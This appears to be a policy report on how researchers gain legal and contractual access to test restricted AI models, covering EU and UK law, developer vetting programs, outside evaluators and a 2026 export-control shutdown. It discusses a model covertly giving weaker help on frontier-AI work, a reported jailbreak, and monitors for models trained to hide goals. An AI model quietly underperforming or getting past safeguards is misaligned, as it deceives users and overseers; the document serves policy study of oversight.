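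The Act's research exceptions are much less helpful to researchers who want to study someone else's prohibited product. Article 2(8) stops applying once a product is on sale, and Article 2(6) does not apply because the seller did not develop the product solely for research. Recital 25 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, states that any other AI system used for research should remain subject to the Act.

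Such a researcher may still be acting lawfully if their own use of the product is not prohibited. Suppose a laboratory buys a tool that claims to read emotions. The Act prohibits using such a tool on people in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Running it on old film clips should be lawful, but running it on students in a lecture hall looks like the prohibited use, even if the purpose is to show that the tool doesn't work.

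Government security researchers have a wider exclusion. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of who does the work. A private laboratory testing a model solely for an intelligence agency would therefore also be excluded.

### The new EU bans on sexual imagery

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds bans to Article 5 on generating child sexual abuse material and on generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

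The bans cover general-purpose products as well as "nudification" apps, so they matter to anyone who tests image generators. A developer breaks the rules by releasing a system without adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. Testing whether the images are reproducible means trying to produce them. As far as the AI Act is concerned, the developer can do this before release under Article 2(8).

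Outside testers who examine a system after its release are in a less secure legal position. The amended Act prohibits use only where the user's purpose is to generate the material, so a red-teamer could argue that their purpose is measurement and the image only a by-product. However, recital 12, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, applies the ban to users who circumvent a system's safeguards to obtain such images, which red-teamers do as part of their work. The recital exempts accidental generation, which would protect a tester who produced an illegal image while studying something else, but probably not one who was trying to produce it.

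The ban on intimate images of adults applies only when the person shown has not consented, so a team can test a model with photographs of its own members who have agreed in writing to the particular experiment.

For child sexual abuse material, which consent cannot make lawful, the regulation makes an exception where "a 'without right' defence applies under national law". The phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which lets member states provide defenses for medical, scientific and similar purposes. A test that is lawful in one member state could therefore be a crime in another. The research exclusions take a project outside the AI Act, but they don't provide a defense to a charge under national criminal law.

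### Britain's authorized testers

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in dealing with that problem. Generating an image of child sexual abuse with AI is a crime there, so a tester who produces one while checking a model's safeguards risks prosecution. Even creating one inadvertently could be an offense, according to *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and has them taken down. Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test directly whether a model can generate such images. Most have used indirect and imperfect methods instead, according to UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

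Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to create, by regulations, defenses for people whom the Secretary of State has authorized to test technology. The testing must have one of two purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material
- testing whether the technology can be used to create it

A charity that finds a suspicious model on an offenders' forum would rely on the investigation purpose, while a developer checking a general-purpose image generator before release would rely on the testing purpose.

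The government's original clause covered only child sexual abuse material. Amendments in November 2025 extended it to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and other kinds of child abuse content. Hanson's example of the last was advice on grooming, which language models can write, so the extended clause covers them as well as image generators. Section 112 lists the offenses to which the regulations may provide a defense, and ministers can amend the list by further regulations.

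The Act does not define who may apply. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child protection organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. UK AISI expects the government to authorize only "a small number of organisations". Neither names universities as possible testers, although UK AISI plans to consult academics on the conditions. In *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a letter to a committee of the Scottish Parliament, policing minister Sarah Jones explained that one authority would decide on applications for the whole UK, based on applicants' compliance with the safeguards and not their location.

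Those safeguards have not yet been written. The Act allows the regulations to attach conditions to an authorization, provide for its suspension or withdrawal, charge fees and make a breach a criminal offense punishable with a fine. UK AISI and the Home Office are to design the conditions with outside experts. The aims so far are to keep illegal content from leaking, set clear limits on the testing and protect the wellbeing of the researchers, who may have to look at a model's output.

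Testers cannot yet use the scheme. Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers make regulations, which Parliament must then approve, as Hanson told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government does not appear to have published any. Until it does, a tester who generates one of these images has no defense under section 111, whatever their purpose or precautions.

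The delay could matter more once section 72 of the Act takes effect. That section, which was not in force in August 2026, makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. One of its defenses covers a person who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A charity examining a seized model would have a decent argument under that defense, but would have to make it in court after being charged. An authorization would settle the question beforehand, so it would be sensible for ministers to make the testing regulations before they bring section 72 into force.

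The regulations will also have to settle how far a tester may alter a model. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of letting organizations possess an illegal image generator to find out what it can do. But offenders often train an ordinary open-weight model further on abuse images, and a tester who wanted to know how easily someone could strip a model's safeguards might have to make an illegal generator. The regulations could permit this, because Section 112 lists the whole offense, including making and adapting. If they permit only possession, British testers may be able to give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse a model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

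Jones described the defense as "narrow and voluntary", and section 111 does not require developers to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. UK AISI warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run on their own machines.

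### Exempting a purpose, licensing a person or waiving a ban

The EU's exemption depends on the purpose of the work, Britain plans to license particular testers, and section 1532 requires a waiver for each use. Texas universities allow exceptions only for certain purposes and also require a senior official's approval.

Exemptions based on purpose let researchers start soonest. A doctoral student can begin an experiment the day she thinks of it, without persuading an official that it is worthwhile. But she has to judge for herself whether she qualifies, and may learn that she was wrong only when a regulator disagrees. Large developers have lawyers to make that judgment, while a student is more likely to drop the project or never notice the problem.

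A license largely removes that doubt. A licensed organization can test new models as they appear, under conditions it already knows, and the government can withdraw the license if the organization is careless. But the government must choose who gets a license. If Britain authorizes mostly developers, companies will be testing their own models, and few outsiders will be able to check the results. Section 111 does not require the government to publish the names of those it authorizes or its reasons for refusing others.

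Waivers let an official match the precautions to the project, which is useful when the danger depends on where the model will run. DeepSeek poses a different risk on an isolated laboratory machine than on a network that holds military plans. However, waivers cause delay with each new project or model unless they are broadly drafted. Officials also have a reason to refuse or postpone even good requests, because they may well be blamed if a waiver leads to a leak but are unlikely to be blamed if a refusal leaves a flaw undiscovered.

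Licensing seems the right choice for tests involving child sexual abuse material, because the tests can produce illegal images, some of them of real children, and a general research exemption would give offenders an excuse that police would find hard to disprove. Those reasons do not apply to DeepSeek's weights, which anyone not covered by the bans can download and run at home. The worries with DeepSeek are leaked data and hidden flaws, and both depend more on the researcher's setup than on who the researcher is. An exemption based on purpose, with fixed isolation rules, would address them with less burden than a waiver. Section 6604 comes close to this for the intelligence agencies, and Texas A&M's control plans could serve the same function if the university approved a standard plan once and let laboratories reuse it.

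## How developers give vetted researchers models they withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI license people to use the models they withhold, much as Britain plans to license testers of image generators, but the companies themselves write the conditions, judge the applicants and decide when to end access. Both companies designed their programs mainly for people who defend computer networks or develop medicines. A researcher who wants to study the model itself has to fit into one of those groups or wait for an invitation.

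### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cyber program

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first such program, let organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to test their own defenses. It began with about 50 participants, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June 2026 Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

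Anthropic had no formal admissions process at that stage, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organizations spending two months lobbying the company for access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* listed "safety testers" among the groups the company would favor next, along with infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications.

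OpenAI's Trusted Access program for cybersecurity takes the same approach. By June, the company was vetting researchers and organizations and giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes GPT-6 Cyber, presumably a successor, in its benchmark comparisons.

Some customers benefit from a withheld model without using it directly. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This is useful to defenders, but testers learn little about the model because the product determines the task.

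### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms in force since October 6. Each of the three tiers gives access to Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with the hacking safeguards relaxed to suit the tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorized penetration testing, building exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
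| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Independent researchers apply for Defense Access on a paid plan. They must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. Testers tend to run experiments from scripts that rely on such keys, so some will have to rebuild their setup to use short-lived credentials.

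Red Team Access requires much more. The organization must attest that it runs background checks, controls its devices and limits outbound network traffic. It must also prove that it does red-team work. An established security firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE catalog, the standard public register of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

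Universities may apply, but the evidence requirements do not suit them well. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house red teams, security firms and government red teams. A computer science group that studies how well models write exploits is none of these. It could apply as the university's in-house red team, but would then need proof of the university's security program, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for a year, and confirmation that someone with authority over the target systems had approved each test.

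Running ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that CAISI used on GLM-5.2, appears to require Red Team Access because its tasks consist of developing exploits. A doctoral student applying on her own can get only Defense Access. Even an approved university would have to ask whether benchmarking is permitted. By default, approval covers security work on the organization's own code and systems, plus bug-bounty research and vulnerability disclosure that it does independently. Measuring a model's abilities doesn't clearly fit either category.

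Anthropic also prohibits some requests in every tier, including any that state malicious intent. Read literally, this rule would bar an academic from testing Mythos with CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even though she would want the model to refuse them.

### Refusals, appeals and withdrawal

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organization away: its main business is outside defense, Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or it operates in a country where the authorities could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A defense laboratory that needs a waiver to test DeepSeek for the Pentagon could therefore also face extra scrutiny when it asks Anthropic for Mythos.

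A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The terms do not offer an appeal to a different reviewer. An applicant who requests an upper tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

Approved users complain instead that the safeguards still block work their tier allows. An approval email from Anthropic (2026), which a recipient posted in September, offered a form for reporting such false positives and promised that staff would review each reported block. The email, which predates the three tiers, also warned that some work, including ransomware development, would stay blocked whatever the user's status.

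Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Using the access to serve customers without separate approval is grounds for removal. If an organization on either of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit through the Claude Console, the company's developer platform, it loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

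It is reasonable for a company to hold these powers over a tool for breaking into computers. They are more worrying for researchers whose work may embarrass the company, because the company decides whether their prompts were legitimate research or a violation. The published conditions do not protect participants who report unwelcome results.

### The biology programs

The public model is stricter for biologists. Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, and at launch the company blocked almost all biology questions. By September, a refined filter intervened 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, but it still sent life sciences research and development work to the less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Safe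 and dangerous requests are hard to separate in biology because, for example, developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos with the biology safeguards relaxed for professional work and all other safeguards left on. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, which helped enroll the first participants. In September, entry was by invitation, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide for laboratories by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply. The company has published far less about how it selects life scientists than about how it selects cyber defenders. On its sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic promises only to notify organizations that may be eligible.

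OpenAI has published more of its conditions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organizations whose biology research is consistent with their institution's mission. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to bind the organization. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees use of the program. Successful applicants can use OpenAI's mainline models for the purposes stated in their application. Access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

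The long list of approved purposes runs from vaccine development to regulatory work and includes "biosafety, biosecurity, and responsible-research activities". A biosecurity group could argue that this last category covers measuring how much the model would help a poisoner. The group would be wise to describe the experiment in its application, since approval extends only to activities described there, and to tell OpenAI if the plan changes.

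OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions, all at its sole discretion. The terms do not provide for an appeal. OpenAI can also change them on reasonable notice, which may only mean posting a new version on its website. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and generally cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the terms. A university will probably want its lawyers to review these two obligations before its biologists seek access.

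OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, which offers a less restricted version of the company's services to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Requiring an existing agreement favors drug companies and large universities over small nonprofits.

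### What vetted users still cannot measure

Because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, the difference between their scores shows roughly how much capability the safeguards hide. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. A tester with only the public version would have underestimated the model by about five points. For the 5.2 versions, the gap on a benchmark of scientific programming was less than one point, 74.6% against 75.3%. The size of the gap depends on how many tasks trigger the filters.

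IntuitionLabs, citing Anthropic's developer documentation, reports that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers, small models that screen requests, for the same categories of harm as Fable 5. Vetted users therefore have reason to keep a record of refusals. The API returns a refusal as a successful response with a label attached, so a script that counts only errors would treat a refusal as an answer.

Government testers can get access that no public program offers. CAISI, for example, ran American models with system-level safeguards disabled, which is the right setup for estimating what a thief could do with stolen weights. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given CAISI and UK AISI several configurations of its systems, from fully protected to unprotected, along with documentation of the safeguards and the scores its classifiers assigned to requests. With those scores, a red-teamer can identify and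 refine attacks that nearly got through, while outsiders can see only that an attack failed.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, as organizations that have tested its models. As the page's title suggests, Anthropic agreed to this testing without being legally required to. The two agencies get access through that agreement rather than an application form, and the public learns what they are free to publish.

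### The Fable 5 dispute

Neither verification program lifts the limit on Fable's help with building frontier language models. Anthropic at first hid this limit from users, and researchers objected that it also affected safety work. For example, a team testing whether a monitor can catch a model that has learned to hide its goals must first train such a model. The team's training code will look much like the code a competitor would write to build a better product, so a filter that checks only the request has little information to tell the two apart.

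The secrecy made this worse. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model or describe the problem in her paper. If she unknowingly gets weaker help, she may spend a week debugging code that Fable could have written properly, or conclude that the method she was testing does not work.

Anthropic's worry about speeding up AI development is serious, and many of the researchers who objected to the safeguards presumably share it. If models can do much of the work of building their successors, developers have less time to find the faults in each generation before the next arrives. Concealing blocks also makes them harder to get around, because a user who can see a block can keep rephrasing the request until something gets through.

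The concealment probably harmed honest users more than competitors. A rival laboratory can test Fable on a private set of training problems, notice that the scores are oddly low and switch to another model, while a graduate student is unlikely to check. Critics suspected that Anthropic was also protecting itself from competitors. This is hard to establish from outside, because a limit that applies to customers but not to the company's own engineers would serve either purpose.

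Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologized. It also corrected the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. According to the change log in a copy of the *Claude Fable 5* card, the safeguards on frontier development are "no longer different in nature" from the others. The correction solved the measurement problem, but the restriction remained, so the safety researchers still didn't have access.

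### Do alignment researchers have a route of their own?

None of the programs described here is for alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The Cyber Verification Program adjusts only the cyber safeguards, the life sciences program adjusts only the biology ones, and OpenAI's programs cover the same two fields. An alignment researcher might qualify for Defense Access if the experiment involves security work, such as testing whether a model plants flaws in code, but no program takes applications for experiments that involve training language models.

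Researchers can get funding more easily than permission to use withheld models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* invites any researcher to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. The credits pay for more queries but don't relax any safeguards.

The other way researchers get access is by invitation. Anthropic received outside reports on Mythos 5.1's alignment before releasing it, and it paid two organizations to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. In June, Anthropic promised to favor safety testers, which might have led to a standing program, but the October tiers have no category for them. Access therefore goes mostly to people Anthropic already knows, and a critic with an awkward hypothesis may have more trouble getting it.

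Part of the explanation may be that alignment researchers are harder to vet. A penetration tester can produce a letter from the target system's owner, and a biologist can point to an institution with a biosafety committee. Nobody issues a comparable document for training a deceptive model, and a skilled alignment researcher could soon take a job at a competing laboratory. A program could approve projects instead of people, requiring a written protocol, a limit on the size of any model trained, and publication of the results. This would be slower than Defense Access but faster than waiting for an invitation.

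### The argument over outside access

The basic argument for letting third parties test withheld models is that developers would otherwise be the only ones assessing them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a checkpoint, or saved version, close to the final Mythos 5.1 to assess several other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review considers this a serious gap because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence for its conclusion and was less confident in it than before. It also questions whether Anthropic let the model use enough computing power during the tests, which an outside tester could settle by rerunning them with more.

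IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, read an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and 110 pages of additional material. On SecureBio's own benchmark, the safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts, so about one in 17 got through. Finding out how much harm the remaining answers could do requires testing the model's knowledge with the safeguards off.

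Developers reply that each additional user of an unfiltered model is another person who could misuse it or have their password stolen. This is a serious objection. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it conceded that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. But Specialized Access already allows as many as 25 people at one organization to practice attacks on power grids and interbank payment systems. It is hard to argue that adding three evaluators at a nonprofit, under the same security controls, would be unacceptable. A better objection is that a defender's access justifies its risk by getting flaws fixed, while an evaluation does so only if somebody acts on the findings.

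Government institutes already do this testing well, but they choose their own priorities and cannot always publish their results. CAISI also belongs to a department with an interest in how American models compare with foreign ones. The more practical limit is a shortage of qualified people. An evaluator who gets a week with a new model may report little more than that he found nothing.

### Europe's code of practice

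The European Union has moved toward requiring outside testing. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules for the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own staff. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Access to this last version resembles what CAISI gets and goes well beyond what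 the Cyber Verification Program offers.

Signatories to the code also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, for testing models or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Signatories may not train their models on evaluators' prompts and results without permission, so evaluators can keep their benchmarks private.

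This commitment is the closest thing to a safe harbor that any of the large developers has accepted for withheld versions of a model. Its weakness is that the company sets and applies the selection criteria, which it publishes, and an "adequate" number of researchers could mean many or few. Researchers whom every company declines to select don't get access to the model or the protection of the promise.

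### METR's review and evaluators inside the labs

Access to documents can change an outsider's conclusions even without new tests. In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

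METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and after seeing them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. To Anthropic's credit, it showed METR unflattering material, and METR then published a critical assessment. But Anthropic chose what to share, and METR was not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's report would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

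In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making more of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their laboratories. These evaluators could see things an API never shows, such as a model that only employees use, a test that staff ran but did not report, or a monitoring alert that nobody followed up.

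David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The charge has some merit because large developers can afford to host evaluators more easily than small ones can, though a law could exempt companies below a certain size. The resident evaluators could also be captured, just as bank examiners who spend years in one bank's offices can come to see its problems as its managers do. Whether evaluators in an AI laboratory would avoid this depends on who pays them, how often they rotate and whether they can publish over the company's objection.

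## When government orders and export controls cut off access

Researchers whom a developer has approved still lose access if a government orders the developer to withdraw the model. Anthropic's vetted partners got Mythos 5 three days before the US Commerce Department intervened on June 12, 2026, and lost it the same evening the public lost Fable 5. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, but Commerce kept the power to intervene again.

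### From release to return

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The terms of the June 26 exemption come from *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown.

| Date | Event | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners | Anyone (Fable 5); trusted partners (Mythos 5) |
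| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for access by any foreign national; Anthropic disables both models | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, for Mythos 5 only | Some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Mythos 5) |
| June 30 | Commerce drops the license requirement for both models | No change until the next day |
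| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Anyone (Fable 5); approved US organizations (Mythos 5), with talks continuing about other partners |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. In theory, it could have sorted Mythos 5's users more easily because it already knew which organizations they worked for. But those organizations also employ foreigners, which is presumably why Commerce's later exemption mentioned their staff.

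### An "is informed" letter

Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China. The June 12 letter instead applied to every foreign person in the world.

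The term "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign persons, a professor with a green card could have used Fable 5 legally, but her doctoral student on a visa could not have.

Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. It applied the regulation to all foreigners, regardless of country or purpose, so a Canadian safety researcher also lost access. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule so broadly.

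The letter also did not go through the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary license applications. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The license was in effect a waiver that only Anthropic, as the exporter, could apply for. Outside researchers had no obvious way to request one. The June 26 exemption helped them only if they worked for one of the chosen infrastructure organizations.

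### Testers who lost the models and testers who kept them

CAISI seems to have kept working during the shutdown. Anthropic reported on June 30 that the agency had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, which Anthropic built during that time.

Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and helps protect classified networks, lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The affected parts reportedly included red teams that had been using Mythos to attack the government's internal networks to find weaknesses. The order, which cited national security, did not bar American citizens, but the red teams had access through Project Glasswing and lost it when Anthropic cut off the project's partners.

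The NSA may have kept some earlier versions under prior arrangements. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds that some American companies in Glasswing kept their preview access. This is consistent with Anthropic's assurance that the order did not affect its other models. A vetted researcher could therefore have continued some experiments on Mythos Preview, but not those that depended on what was new in Mythos 5.

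Foreign institutes had fewer fallback options. UK AISI had tested both models before their release. On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether the institute still had them (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Whether Britain asked for an exemption is disputed. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street did, and that Washington gave the request "zero chance". By late July the institute was running Mythos 5 in cyber tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

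Access became uncertain again in September, this time without a government order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, although comparable American bodies received it. The institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. That month the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

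Anthropic has not explained the decision. British officials reportedly fear that American developers are becoming protectionist, and Anthropic may well have become cautious about foreign testers after just losing two products over access by foreigners. But OpenAI gave UK AISI its GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, so any such caution did not extend to the whole industry.

### Two accounts of the flaw

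Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the letter relied on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that assessing models was CAISI's job.

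Anthropic called the finding narrow and the response disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. These eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

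This comparison is the best public evidence of how serious the flaw was, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. If it is right, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable did little to keep this ability from them, since they could get it from a Chinese model. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers judged both sets of safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the alarm in Sacks' account.

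However, a demonstration may not show how far a bypass can go. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic considered the unprotected model too dangerous to release. If someone could extend a harmless-looking trick until it unlocked most of Mythos's hacking ability, the government would have good reason to act before anyone had proved that the trick could go that far. Anthropic replies that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior, in thousands of hours of trying.

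Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so it also hinders people who use Fable for defensive security work.

### Reporting the next flaw

A researcher who finds a way past a model's safeguards now has to consider that reporting it might cut off everyone's access to the model, including her own. She may be halfway through a study that needs it.

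She also cannot easily predict which findings will have this effect. A member of the House of Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including one that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The member also said that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address that claim. If the claim is true, a government institute's findings did not delay the release, while a company's report a few days later led to a worldwide shutdown.

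Developers also have reason to be more cautious. A company that fears an order may admit fewer outside testers or require them to report only to the company. It might also worry about reports from competitors. Amazon, which reported the findings in this case, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also sells its own AI. One security researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Amazon's staff had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". If so, ordinary defensive work could unintentionally trigger another order.

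The disruption may be worth it for the most dangerous flaws. Anthropic built a fix in about two weeks, with government help, which is quick by the standards of software security. A researcher who thinks a developer is ignoring a serious flaw also now knows that officials may listen. But most findings are minor, and researchers will keep reporting those only if they expect a minor response.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

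- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first of these. A published scale could help researchers predict the consequences of a report, but only if the government agrees to use it. The June letter did not mention any such standard.

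Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of security flaws, for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. At the same time, it promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Researchers who submit serious findings can therefore expect officials to hear about them. Any effect on researchers' willingness to report will be hard to measure, because there is no record of reports that were never filed.

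### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted its next model without a government order. On June 26, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, it previewed the GPT-5.6 series to a "small group of trusted partners" and delayed the wider release at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It also told the government who the partners were. The reported concern was again hacking ability, mainly in the strongest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

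OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The process was nominally voluntary. An executive order of June 2 had asked developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. But Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not do so.

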